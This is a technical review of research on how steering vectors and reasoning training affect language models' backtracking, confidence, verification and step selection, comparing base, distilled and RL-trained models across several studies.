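On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking vector increased backtracking, and subtracting the vector reduced it. Vectors for expressing uncertainty and for testing examples worked the same way. The backtracking and uncertainty vectors were moderately similar, while most other pairs were nearly unrelated. These results measure how much of the text showed each behaviour, not whether the answers were right. Venhoff and colleagues left open whether the same would hold for models trained with RL.

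### A direction the base model has but doesn't use

Ward and colleagues asked whether the backtracking direction existed before the reasoning training. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was made from the base model Llama-3.1-8B by distillation, without reasoning RL.

The distilled model wrote solutions, and GPT-4o marked the backtracks. The researchers ran both models over this same text and computed a difference-of-means vector from each. They got the strongest effects with vectors computed from the residual stream at layer 10, 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, usually around the start of the preceding sentence. A vector from this window has a better chance of capturing something that leads to the backtrack, rather than something that accompanies the word "wait".

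The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding the base model's vector to the distilled model reliably produced backtracking, about as well as adding the distilled model's own vector. Neither vector produced backtracking in the base model.

Several controls make this more convincing. Vectors for other behaviours, such as deduction, had much less effect on the distilled model. Random noise increased the use of "wait" somewhat, but less than the backtracking vector did. Ward and colleagues also multiplied the vector by the model's final output matrix to see which tokens it would promote if it went straight to the output. The base model's layer-10 vector did not promote "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did, but they were worse at inducing backtracking.

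So the pretrained model already distinguished the passages that come before a backtrack, and training taught it to act on that distinction. Distillation seems to have done more than shift the residual stream along this direction, since adding the vector to the base model did not have a similar effect. The layers after layer 10 may have learned to respond to that direction, or backtracking may need several signals at once, and the distilled model may already supply the others.

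Some evidence supports the second explanation. The direction is a poor detector of backtracking, because the stream points along it in many ordinary passages and some backtracks happen without it. Adding the direction induced backtracking at moderate strengths but not at small ones. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals that trigger backtracking.

The experiment covers one model, and it measures backtracking in the base model by counting "wait" and "hmm". This count would miss any steps that Llama-3.1-8B reconsidered without using those words.

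### Steering models that rarely reflect

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, had more success with models that had not been through reasoning training. The pretrained Qwen2.5-1.5B reflected on its work in about 0.6% of its answers to MATH500 problems. When given the opening of a distilled model's solution, cut off just before a "wait", it reflected in 18.6% of cases. Language models tend to continue in the style of the text they are given, so part of this increase may be imitation, but the model could evidently detect places where a reflection would fit.

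For their vector, they compared the stream just before a "wait" with the stream at the same kinds of token (a full stop, say) in passages with no reflection. They didn't add this vector at a constant strength. Their rule was

$$\hat h = h + \alpha\,v\,\langle h, v\rangle$$

This is a gated vector because $\langle h, v\rangle$ depends on the current state $h$. It strengthens an existing tendency towards reflection, and pushes away from reflection when $h$ points away from $v$.

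With this intervention, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 44.8% to 56.8%, and its answers became about twice as long. Its accuracy on the science benchmark GPQA fell from 16.2% to 14.8%. Forcing the model to continue by appending "wait" to its answers raised MATH500 accuracy only to 46.0%, so the extra length alone doesn't explain the gain.

This is compatible with Ward and colleagues' result. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues used a gated vector instead of a fixed one, and the only Llama model they steered had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions. They also mainly reported accuracy and length, which can both increase without more backtracking. Neither group optimized its vector for correct answers, whereas Sinii and colleagues did so by training vectors with RL.

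### Confidence and commitment

Two very different directions can control the same behaviour. In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied what happens just after a model proposes an answer, when it can stop or keep going. They used three 32-billion-parameter models: OLMo-3 Think and Qwen3, whose training included reasoning RL, and the distilled Qwen version of R1. In 84% to 89% of solutions, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but it proposed that answer about five to nine times on average.

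They extracted two directions at these points:

- For the confidence direction, they asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9 after each proposal, then subtracted the average state for low ratings from the average for high ones.
- For the commitment direction, they subtracted the average state at earlier proposals from the average at the last one, after which the model stopped.

The table shows how much each vector could change the model's output, measured as the difference between adding the vector and subtracting it. The first two result columns give the probability that the next word is one like "wait" or "but", and the last two give the model's confidence rating.

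| Model | Backtracking word, confidence vector | Backtracking word, commitment vector | Rating, confidence vector | Rating, commitment vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 32B | 58.5 points | 55.6 points | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 64.5 points | 64.1 points | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 74.4 points | 81.4 points | 6.1 | 0.6 |

The confidence and commitment vectors both strongly affect backtracking, but only the confidence vector has much effect on the rating. The two are nearly orthogonal (average cosine similarity 0.028). The commitment vector seems to act closer to the output. Subtracting it promotes words such as "However" and "But", and in OLMo-3 adding it promotes the marker that ends the reasoning. The confidence vector is associated with words such as "flawless" in one direction and "questionable" in the other.

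Continuously adding the confidence vector after an intermediate proposal made the models write about 1,300 fewer tokens and make about four fewer proposals, with little loss of accuracy. Subtracting it made them write about 2,500 more tokens. Adding it from the start of a solution was riskier and lowered OLMo-3's accuracy on the 2026 AIME from 80.8% to 75.8%.

Without any steering, states further along the confidence direction were more likely to come just before the model committed to its answer in OLMo-3 (correlation of 0.49) and Qwen3 (0.64). The distilled model showed no such correlation (0.00). RL may strengthen this connection, but the three models differ in too many other ways to be sure. Cheng and colleagues suggest tracking the direction through training to find out.

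A direction that predicts something may fail to control it. In *The Halt Vector*, Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026) compared two directions in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The halt vector separated the parts of a solution before and after the model had settled on the right answer, and the other direction came from a guessing game. They distinguished the states they were built from about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.78. In a steering test at layer 6, steering strength correlated with reasoning length at −0.60 for the halt vector but only 0.09 for the guessing-game vector.

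### Verification

There is less causal evidence on verification than on backtracking. Venhoff and colleagues had no label for verification, and their closest label was for testing an example.

The most detailed study is *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* by Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025). They used RL to train the base model Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The trained model tried one combination after another and wrote a verdict after each, such as "this works" or, if the target was 28, "not 28". Linear probes on the hidden states predicted the coming verdict with over 90% accuracy after the first few layers. Adding a probe's direction to the hidden states could reverse the verdict, making the model accept a wrong answer or reject a right one.

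Lee and colleagues also traced part of the mechanism. Of the model's 576 attention heads, 33 attended to the target number when the model reached a correct result. These heads activate parts of later MLPs that promote words such as "success". Disabling as few as three of the heads stopped the model from recognising correct solutions. They found similar components in the base model before RL.

Verification is unusually easy in Countdown because the target is in the prompt and the model only has to compare two numbers. A vector that reverses the verdict controls the model's output about a check but does not make the check more accurate.

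Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, looked for a direction that would improve the reasoning itself. They trained a 3-million-parameter model from scratch on Countdown solutions with explicit backtracking. By the end of a solution, probes could predict with an AUROC of about 0.94 whether its final answer would be correct. But none of the directions they found consistently improved the model's reasoning, even those optimized to make correct answers more likely. The model is tiny and was not trained with RL, so larger reasoning models may behave differently.

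A model can also write out a correct check and then not use it. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) examines cases where earlier mistakes led a model to a wrong answer despite a correct check in its text. Steering the model to use the check fixed at best about 51% of these cases.

### What base models already do

Models other than DeepSeek-V3-Base also reflect on their work before any RL. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) reports that models can correct themselves even during pretraining, when the experimenter gives them flawed reasoning followed by "Wait,".

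How often a base model backtracks and checks its work may affect how much it gains from RL. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown for 250 steps. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen backtracked and verified its work much more often than Llama.

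Qwen and Llama differ in many ways, so the researchers also changed Llama's behaviour directly. When they fine-tuned it on solutions that contained backtracking and other useful habits, then ran the same RL, it matched or exceeded Qwen. It did just as well when all the solutions were wrong, as long as they showed the same habits. Solutions of the same length filled with placeholder tokens left it at roughly 30% to 35%. Further pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text rich in these habits also brought Llama close to Qwen, while similar text without them did not.

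This is good evidence that a model benefits more from RL on Countdown if it already backtracks and checks. But Countdown is a puzzle that requires search, so it rewards these habits directly. It is less certain that they matter as much in other subjects.

### More "wait" or better correction

Kou and colleagues found that RL seldom introduces the word "wait". They examined 18 RL runs on pretrained Qwen and Mistral models that hardly used the word. Accuracy on MATH500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, and in 17 of the 18 runs the trained model still wrote "wait" less than once in 20,000 tokens. By contrast, 13 of 14 models fine-tuned on reasoning solutions began using the word. The next table shows some of their results, including one for OLMo-3 7B, whose developers added reasoning solutions to the later part of its pretraining.

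| Starting model | Training | MATH500 before and after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | RL (Open-Reasoner-Zero) | 10.8%, 91.4% | 0, under 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | distillation from R1 | 35.8%, 89.5% | under 0.01, 3.25 |
| OLMo-3 7B | RL | 52.3%, 84.9% | 5.07, 12.68 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, first fine-tuned to write "wait" | RL | 41.0%, 77.6% | 7.52, 0 |

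The prompt format lowered the first starting score, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. In the last row, 400 steps of RL completely removed the word while accuracy nearly doubled.

A model can check its work without writing "wait". Late in Gandhi and colleagues' run, Qwen stopped writing comments about its attempts and just tried one combination after another until it found the answer.

To test whether "wait" responds to mistakes, Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 7B pairs of partial solutions, one correct and one with an arithmetic error inserted, and let the model continue. Before RL, it wrote "wait" within two sentences in 47.1% of cases with an error and 19.9% of cases without. After RL, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. They summarized the difference with a standard measure of sensitivity,

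$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the rate after errors, $F$ is the rate after correct steps, and $z$ converts a rate to a position on the bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). It rose from 0.77 to 1.29. If RL had only made the model readier to write "wait" everywhere, with $d'$ still at 0.77, then reaching 73.7% after errors would have meant writing it after about 45% of correct passages too. So this RL run made the word a better sign of an error as well as a more common one. RL that followed supervised fine-tuning changed the sensitivity much less.

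The test counts how often the model reacts to an error, whether or not it then corrects the error. Reconsidering can also make answers worse. In Jayabahu and Adeleke's distilled 7B model, reasoning past the best stopping point turned a right answer into a wrong one on 21.0% of problems and a wrong answer into a right one on 5.1%.

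## Learning when to use each reasoning step

To backtrack, a model must be able to start over and to recognise when it should. Ward and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B already distinguished the passages that come before a backtrack, but didn't act on the distinction. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that a base model can already carry out every kind of step in a solution, from restating the question to doing the arithmetic, and that reasoning training mostly teaches it when to use each one.

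To test this, they had a base model write solutions while a trained model chose the kind of step to take next. This recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap on average for four models trained with RL from models that had only been pretrained, and about 11% for distilled models. These figures come from the revised paper for ICML 2026, which differs a good deal from the 2025 version in method and results.

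In constructive model diffing, researchers try to rebuild the difference between a base model and a trained one from parts that people can interpret. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, these parts are category vectors, each meant to induce one kind of reasoning step in the base model, and a classifier that determines when to apply each vector.

### Sorting sentences into categories

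Venhoff and colleagues first needed a list of the kinds of steps that a trained model takes. They split its solutions into sentences and averaged the model's hidden state over each sentence. Then they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each average from a few entries in a learned list of directions:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

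Here $x$ is the sentence's average, $\hat x$ is the reconstruction, and TopK keeps the three largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Training makes $\hat x$ as close to $x$ as possible.

Researchers usually give a sparse autoencoder many more entries than the hidden state has dimensions. Venhoff and colleagues used only 5 to 15, so each entry has to cover a broad type of sentence. They categorized each sentence by its strongest entry. They trained the autoencoder on about 430,000 sentences from solutions to questions in law, medicine, physics and other subjects, then had another language model name each category from examples. One RL-trained model's categories include "Problem Decomposition", "Performing Calculations" and "Case-by-Case Evaluation".

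The categories may overlap more than their names suggest. In the 2025 version, the autoencoder's directions for different categories had cosine similarities near 1, so the researchers had a language model judge whether the descriptions were distinct. They argue that their main result requires only a reasonable set of categories, and that other ways of grouping the sentences would probably work too.

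### Training a vector for each category

The autoencoder's directions describe how the trained model's sentences differ from one another. Adding them to the base model wouldn't necessarily have any useful effect, so Venhoff and colleagues trained new vectors for that purpose:

1. The trained model writes solutions to 9,794 questions, about half of them from the training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. The solutions stop at 2,048 tokens.
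2. The base model reads each solution and predicts every next token. Wherever its top choice differs from the token that the trained model wrote, the position becomes a training example.
3. The autoencoder reads the trained model's hidden state at that position and assigns a category.
4. Training adjusts the vector for that category so that the base model gives the trained model's token a higher probability.

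If the trained model wrote "Let's check x = 0" where the base model would have written "The answer is", the position just before "Let's" becomes a training example for whichever category the autoencoder selects.

A small neural network learns at the same time how strongly to apply each vector. If $h$ is the base model's hidden state and $c$ is the category, the steered state is

$$h' = h + \alpha_c(h)\,v_c, \qquad \alpha_c(h)\ge 0$$

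The vector $v_c$ never changes, but its strength $\alpha_c(h)$ depends on the current state, so it acts more like a gated vector than a fixed one. Results varied between training runs. For each pair of models, Venhoff and colleagues trained three sets of vectors and kept the set that recovered the largest share of the gap on 788 separate questions.

### The hybrid model

In the finished hybrid, the base model generates the solution while the trained model processes the same text. At every token, the autoencoder assigns the trained model's hidden state to a category. When the hybrid steers, it adds that category's vector to the base model's residual stream.

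One test problem asks for the largest possible value of $|a|+|b|+|c|$ if the quadratic $ax^2+bx+c$ stays between −1 and 1 for every $x$ from 0 to 1. The base model, Qwen2.5-32B, failed without steering. With steering at about 12% of tokens, it first got 1, wrote that this seemed too low, and returned to the constraints. It then tried $a=8$, $b=-8$, $c=1$ and gave the correct answer, 17, though it hadn't shown that no larger value was possible.

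In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the four RL models from Qwen2.5 models, with no fine-tuning beforehand and no KL penalty. They trained the 32B model for 1,100 steps on 129,000 problems, mostly in mathematics, and then for another 100 steps on the 13,000 that were hardest for it. Each step used 8,192 answers, so the first 1,100 steps used about 9 million, more than R1-Zero's whole run.

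The table shows how much the hybrid steered for each trained model. The last column gives the category with the most steered tokens on MATH500. ORZ stands for Open-Reasoner-Zero.

| Trained model | Training | Categories | Tokens steered, GSM8K | Tokens steered, MATH500 | Most used category, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | RL | 10 | 7.1% | 5.9% | Algebraic manipulation (36%) |
| ORZ-1.5B | RL | 10 | 8.8% | 4.9% | Substitution and computation (19%) |
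| ORZ-7B | RL | 10 | 6.9% | 5.9% | Stepwise analysis (29%) |
| ORZ-32B | RL | 15 | 11.5% | 12.2% | Performing calculations (37%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | distillation | 15 | 15.8% | 12.0% | Self-prompts such as "Let me think" (23%) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | distillation | 15 | 17.6% | 12.5% | Restating the question (23%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | distillation | 5 | 15.0% | 12.9% | Restating the problem (82%) |
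| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | distillation | 15 | 23.3% | 23.4% | Evaluating expressions (41%) |
| QwQ-32B | fine-tuning and RL | 10 | 28.6% | 22.7% | Arithmetic (27%) |

The hybrid generally steered more tokens for the distilled models but recovered far less of their gap. The 11% average includes QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model whose training combined fine-tuning with RL. The four purely distilled models average about 8.5%.

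*Sparse but Critical* found that supervised fine-tuning changes the output at many more positions than RL does, which may make distilled models harder to imitate with occasional steering. Distillation can also add knowledge that the base model lacks, and a dozen vectors could hardly supply that. So the claim that training teaches a model when to reason rather than how has much better support for RL than for distillation.

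### How much of the gap is due to prompting

For the two larger RL-trained models, ORZ-7B and ORZ-32B, the hybrid recovered 88% to 94% of the gap on GSM8K's grade-school problems. On MATH500 and another 1,000 problems from the same competition dataset, it recovered about 49% to 60%.

The GSM8K figures look better than they are because the models received different prompts. The base model and the hybrid were given little more than "Answer the following question", while the trained models were also told to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. Venhoff and colleagues kept the base prompt minimal so that the vectors, not the prompt, would have to induce the reasoning. This makes the comparison between the base model and the hybrid fair, but it also widens the gap between the base and trained models.

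In the 2025 version, the base model's prompt did ask for step-by-step reasoning. Qwen2.5-32B then solved 92.6% of the GSM8K problems without steering, and QwQ-32B solved 96.4%, so there was little left to recover. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives scores for the same base models with four worked examples in the prompt:

| Base model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 41.6% | 19.5% |
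| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68.5% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.4% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 92.9% | 57.7% |

On GSM8K, four worked examples help the base models about as much as the hybrids' vectors and trained model do. Competition problems are a better test of the claim, because the hybrids score far higher on them than the base models do with examples. On these problems, the hybrid recovers only about half of the gap for the larger models.

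### What happens with the wrong vectors or the wrong timing

In three experiments in the 2025 version, Venhoff and colleagues removed or scrambled part of the hybrid, using Qwen2.5-32B with QwQ-32B on MATH500. This version of the hybrid also had a general vector, trained on complete QwQ solutions to capture features common to all of them, such as writing in the first person. The last column is calculated from the accuracies.

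| Version | Accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.4% | 0% |
| General vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
| General vector plus random vectors | 77.2% | 60% |
| General vector plus category vectors, category chosen at random | 77.8% | 63% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% | 91% |
| QwQ-32B | 86.4% | 100% |

Choosing the category at random removed nearly all the benefit of the category vectors, which is good evidence that the hybrid's choice of vector at a given moment matters. But the general vector, which doesn't depend on the kind of step, had already recovered more than half of the gap. "Learning when" therefore describes only the remaining 7 or so points of the 21-point improvement.

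The random vectors are a weaker control. Each had a length of 1, and if the trained vectors were much longer, the random ones may have been too short to change the output.

In the 2025 hybrid, the trained model helped choose the words as well as the kind of step. At each steered token, the hybrid tried several steering strengths, and for the smaller models it also varied how many earlier tokens to steer. It then kept the candidate token to which the trained model gave the highest probability. Choosing among candidates this way seems to have mattered. For Qwen2.5-14B on MATH500, the hybrid recovered 38.7% of the gap with a narrow set of options and 58.2% with a wider set of up to 50 combinations.

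The conference version instead sets the strength with the small neural network, and trains only that network and the category vectors. In the 2025 version, the headline result was that QwQ-32B recovered 91% of its gap on MATH500, but the conference version's averages with and without QwQ imply that it now recovers roughly 20% across the benchmarks. The prompt and the training method also changed, so the loss of the word choice may be only part of the reason for the lower recovery.

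### What the hybrid doesn't recover

Several factors could explain why the hybrid leaves 40% to 51% of the gap open on competition problems for the 7B and 32B RL models.

The training solutions stopped at 2,048 tokens. Hard problems tend to need longer solutions, so the vectors may have been trained on few examples of what the trained model does late in a hard problem, such as returning to an abandoned idea. Retraining the vectors on complete solutions would test this.

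The categories may also be too coarse. ORZ-32B has a single vector for "Performing Calculations", so a long division and an integral get the same direction, and only the strength can vary. More categories, or several directions per category, might recover more.

Or the base model may make more mistakes within each step. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it has a 95% chance of completing 5 steps without an error but only a 74% chance of completing 30. A small gain in reliability would therefore help much more on competition problems, which take more steps, than on GSM8K. If this explanation is right, RL also improved how the model carries out its steps, which would count against Venhoff and colleagues' claim.

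In the token-swapping experiments, Qwen2.5-32B could carry out most of a hard solution when an RL-trained model supplied less than a tenth of the tokens. This is some evidence against the idea that the base model failed because it made errors within the steps. However, those few tokens might be where the base model would have made its errors, so the experiments don't settle whether it did the steps incorrectly or used them at the wrong time.

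### How much reasoning goes into the timing

The hybrid's vectors are simple, but the rule for applying them is complex because the hybrid runs the whole trained model at every token, on the problem and everything written so far. If the trained model detects that the last line is wrong, or that a substitution would help, it can pass on that information through its choice of category. Deciding what to do next is a large part of solving a hard problem, so a model that learns only when to use each step may still have learned a great deal.

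The strength network adds a learned rule that no single vector contains. For the 7B model, the ten category vectors contain about 36,000 numbers, while the network that sets their strength has about 1.8 million. Venhoff and colleagues trained the network to reproduce the trained model's next tokens. Its output varied widely, averaging 9.95 with a standard deviation of 7.34 for ORZ-32B on MATH500.

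The vectors were also trained on the trained model's tokens. A vector that makes the right next token more likely could be activating a reasoning skill in the base model or supplying a word that leads the base model in the right direction. In the 2025 version, Venhoff and colleagues rule out the second possibility, arguing that 15 vectors can't hold enough information to produce suitable words for hundreds of problems.

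That argument leaves out the information in the timing of the steering. In a 500-token solution with 60 steered tokens and 15 categories, the choice of which tokens to steer and which vectors to use can carry almost 500 bits, while an AIME answer takes about 10. So the small number of vectors doesn't limit how much guidance the trained model can give, though nothing suggests that it is encoding answers this way.

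A few well-placed words can also have a large effect. In *Sparse but Critical*, an average of about 13 tokens (words or word pieces) from an RL-trained model raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 5.3% to over 14%, slightly above the trained model's 12.7%. So steering only 5% to 12% of tokens doesn't show that the hybrid works by activating whole reasoning skills.

The slogan has nevertheless spread to a January 2026 survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, which concludes that base models inherently have these reasoning abilities and that RL-trained models learn when to activate them. The hybrid supports only the narrower claim that a base model can do much of the problem-solving with its own weights when an RL-trained model guides it step by step. A stronger test would remove the trained model once the vectors are ready and have a small classifier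 choose the category from the base model's hidden state alone. If that worked nearly as well, the timing rule would be simple enough to call a minor addition to the base model.

### Why a constant backtracking vector failed

Ward and colleagues' backtracking vector had no visible effect on a base model. This doesn't necessarily contradict the hybrid's success, because the two experiments differ in most of the ways that matter.

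Ward and colleagues used a difference of means, which may not give a direction that makes the base model backtrack. They added their vectors constantly. Venhoff and colleagues trained their vectors for their effect on the base model's output, and applied them at chosen moments with varying strength.

The hybrid's best results don't depend on a backtracking vector either. None of the four Open-Reasoner-Zero models has a category for backtracking or self-checking. The nearest is ORZ-32B's "Evaluating Options", for sentences that weigh one possible answer against the problem. The distilled models do have such categories, with sentences like "Wait, hold on, is that correct?", and the hybrid recovers little for them. The lack of such a category in ORZ-32B fits Kou and colleagues' finding that the model hardly ever writes "wait". Hu, Zhang and colleagues did see more pronounced reflection in its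 answers after about step 680, but they also counted words such as "however" and "alternatively".

The experiments share a base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and their results for it on hard problems broadly agree. In the 2025 version, steering raised the base model's accuracy on MATH500 from 27.8% to 29.6%, while the distilled model scored 79.8%.

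## Training fixed vectors instead of weights

Ward and colleagues computed their backtracking vector by averaging, so a better-chosen vector might still have worked on the base model. Sinii and colleagues instead trained the vectors, using the same kind of reward that reasoning RL uses to train the weights. Each layer adds the same vector at every token, so if these vectors match the accuracy of full training, the gain doesn't require new weights that respond to the input.

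### Vectors, LoRA and full training

In the first version of the study, from May 2025, all the vectors started at zero, so training began with the model unchanged. Sinii and colleagues sampled 16 to 128 answers per problem and gave a reward of 1 to each answer with the right result inside a LaTeX box. For Llama-3.1-8B, one vector per layer means training 131,072 numbers, equal to 0.0016% of the model's parameter count.

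The vectors were compared with full training and with rank-4 LoRA on the final matrix of each MLP. This LoRA adds four directions whose strengths depend on the input. In the Llama models, it has about 18 times as many trained parameters as the vector method.

The table shows accuracy when the training and test problems came from the same dataset, either GSM8K or the harder MATH. Each score is an average over eight sampled answers per problem.

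| Model | Dataset | Before training | Full training | LoRA | Vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6% | 78.9% | 76.5% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 1.5% | 44.5% | 53.7% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3% | 86.5% | 85.4% | 79.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.7% | 70.4% | 69.4% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.1% | 76.5% | 74.2% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 0.8% | 27.4% | 24.3% | 22.1% |
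| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH | 32.5% | 52.4% | 50.4% | 50.8% |

The vectors beat full training in one row, tied with it in another, and recovered 80% to 94% of its gain in the rest. With vectors, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 4 to 7 points below full training in every combination of training and test set, including the two where the datasets differed. LoRA came within two points of full training for this model, so the model may have needed a change that varies with the input, or more trainable parameters. Sinii and colleagues write that LoRA always closes the remaining gap, but for the pretrained Llama model it was still 2 to 3 points below full training.

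The vectors' win over full training for Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH is harder to interpret. Sinii and colleagues attribute it to the regularizing effect of training so few numbers, but full training may also just have gone badly. LoRA beat full training by even more, 9 points, and full training used a learning rate of 0.00002, 20 times the rate common in RL. They acknowledge trying only a narrow range of settings.

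Both the advantage and the shortfall for the small Qwen models nearly disappeared in later runs. *Think small*, a poster on the same work by Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, compares seven models' average scores on six maths benchmarks, including AIME 2024 and 2025, after training on the problems used for DeepScaleR.

| Model | Before training | Full training | Vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3% | 22.7% | 23.2% |
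| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 37.1% | 36.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1% | 41.3% | 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1% | 33.6% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8% | 43.5% | 43.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7% | 26.1% | 26.1% |

Six of the seven models scored within a point of full training. In the seventh, the pretrained Llama model, the vectors recovered 68% of the gain.

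Full training and trained vectors can have similar average scores but differ on the hardest problems, though the available scores are too noisy to tell. In one set of runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, full training scored 30.0% on AIME 2024 and the vectors scored 18.9%, but on AIME 2025 the vectors scored 17.8% and full training scored 13.3%. Each set has 30 problems, so the gaps are about three problems in 2024 and one in 2025.

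The same pattern appears in image and video generators. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) fitted fixed vectors to imitate RL-trained generators, much as *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* does with language models. The vectors recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the reward gain in six image models, and 89.8% and 111.9% in two video models. They also trained vectors directly with RL on two tasks, rendering text and matching human preferences, and the gains on both were slightly larger than those from training the weights.

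### Whether a vector can only amplify

In the first version, Sinii and colleagues concluded that RL doesn't create fundamentally new abilities. Their argument depends on the explicit working assumption that a steering vector can amplify a network's existing features but can't create new ones. If so, any ability a vector brings out must already have been in the network. In the abstract of the published version, from November 2025, they dropped this argument and presented the result as a limit on how many parameters the training needs.

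The assumption is doubtful, because the layers after the vector are nonlinear. Suppose a neuron adds two signals, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, then subtracts 1 and outputs the result if it is positive. It responds only when both signals are present. If a steering vector raises its input by 1, the neuron outputs $a+b$ and responds to either signal, even though its weights haven't changed. Later layers can combine thousands of changes like this.

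The frozen weights also turn a fixed vector into different shifts for different tokens as it passes through the network. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii and colleagues added a trained vector at the first layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and compared the resulting shift at each token with the average shift. The cosine similarity was 0.96 one layer later and fell to 0.31 near the end of the network, then rose to 0.57 at the last layer.

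Vectors can also teach a model a task that was probably rare in its pretraining data. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about internal states inserted into it. Developers normally train one with LoRA. The forum post *trained steering vectors may work as activation oracles* reports surprisingly good results from training only vectors in Qwen3-8B. That meant training about 295,000 parameters, compared with 175 million for LoRA. If this ability still counts as latent because a vector can teach it, the claim that RL only brings out latent abilities doesn't rule out much.

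In the first version, Sinii and colleagues also tried to interpret the vectors using the tokens they most resemble. They compared each vector with the output direction of every token and had another language model sort the 50 closest tokens into topics. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the vector at layer 17 was close to words such as "correctness" and "confirmation". Sinii and colleagues suggest that Llama checks its reasoning steps at this stage. The evidence is weak because they told the sorting model to find common topics, and because 14 more layers process the vector before it affects the output.

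### One layer at a time

When every layer has its own vector, it is hard to tell what any one of them contributes. The next table gives the follow-up's average accuracy on the same six benchmarks when only one layer had a trained vector. "Sampled" means the model drew each token from its unmodified probabilities, and "greedy" means it always took the most probable token.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, sampled | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, greedy | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, sampled | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, greedy |
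|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.3% | 24.8% | 11.7% | 21.5% |
| Vector at last layer | 29.4% | 38.7% | 14.7% | 21.6% |
| Vector at second-to-last layer | 36.9% | 39.6% | 20.1% | 23.1% |
| Best single vector | 40.1% | 43.9% | 24.7% | 26.6% |
| Full training | 43.8% | 46.0% | 26.4% | 28.4% |

With sampling, the best single vector recovered about 88% of the gain from full training in both models. Choosing the best of about 30 layers by test score inflates this figure slightly.

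The choice of layer can greatly affect the result. In Qwen, vectors at layers 23 and 24 reached about 21%, while those at layers 22 and 25 reached 35.5% and 38.2%. Sinii and colleagues traced the drop to the normalization step at the start of layer 25. When they trained a vector just after that step, most of the drop disappeared.

The last-layer vector recovered 51% of the gain measured with sampling in Qwen. It mostly promotes "To" as the first word of the answer, and its cosine similarity with that token is 0.37. Adding "To" to the prompt instead of using the vector gained 10 to 11 points under both sampling and greedy decoding. An answer that starts with "To" may be more likely to continue with something like "To solve this, we first..." and so become a worked solution.

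In Llama, the last-layer vector recovered only 20% of the sampled gain and wasn't closely aligned with any token; the highest similarity was about 0.12, for variants of "final" and "Step". The vector mainly promoted "Step" at the start of an answer, and adding that word to the prompt also helped. With greedy decoding, the added word did better than the vector, probably because the word directly affects only the opening, while the vector also alters every later token, whether or not that helps. Training on a different set of problems led to the same two words, "To" for Qwen and "Step" for Llama.

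### The second-to-last layer

A vector added at the second-to-last layer passes through only one more layer before the output, so its path is fairly easy to trace. Sinii and colleagues added Qwen's trained vector at different points in that final layer. When they added it after the whole layer, accuracy fell to about the level of the last-layer vector. When they added it between attention and the MLP, more than half of the accuracy gain remained. Feeding it to the value part of one attention head restored the rest, while changing what the heads attend to had little effect.

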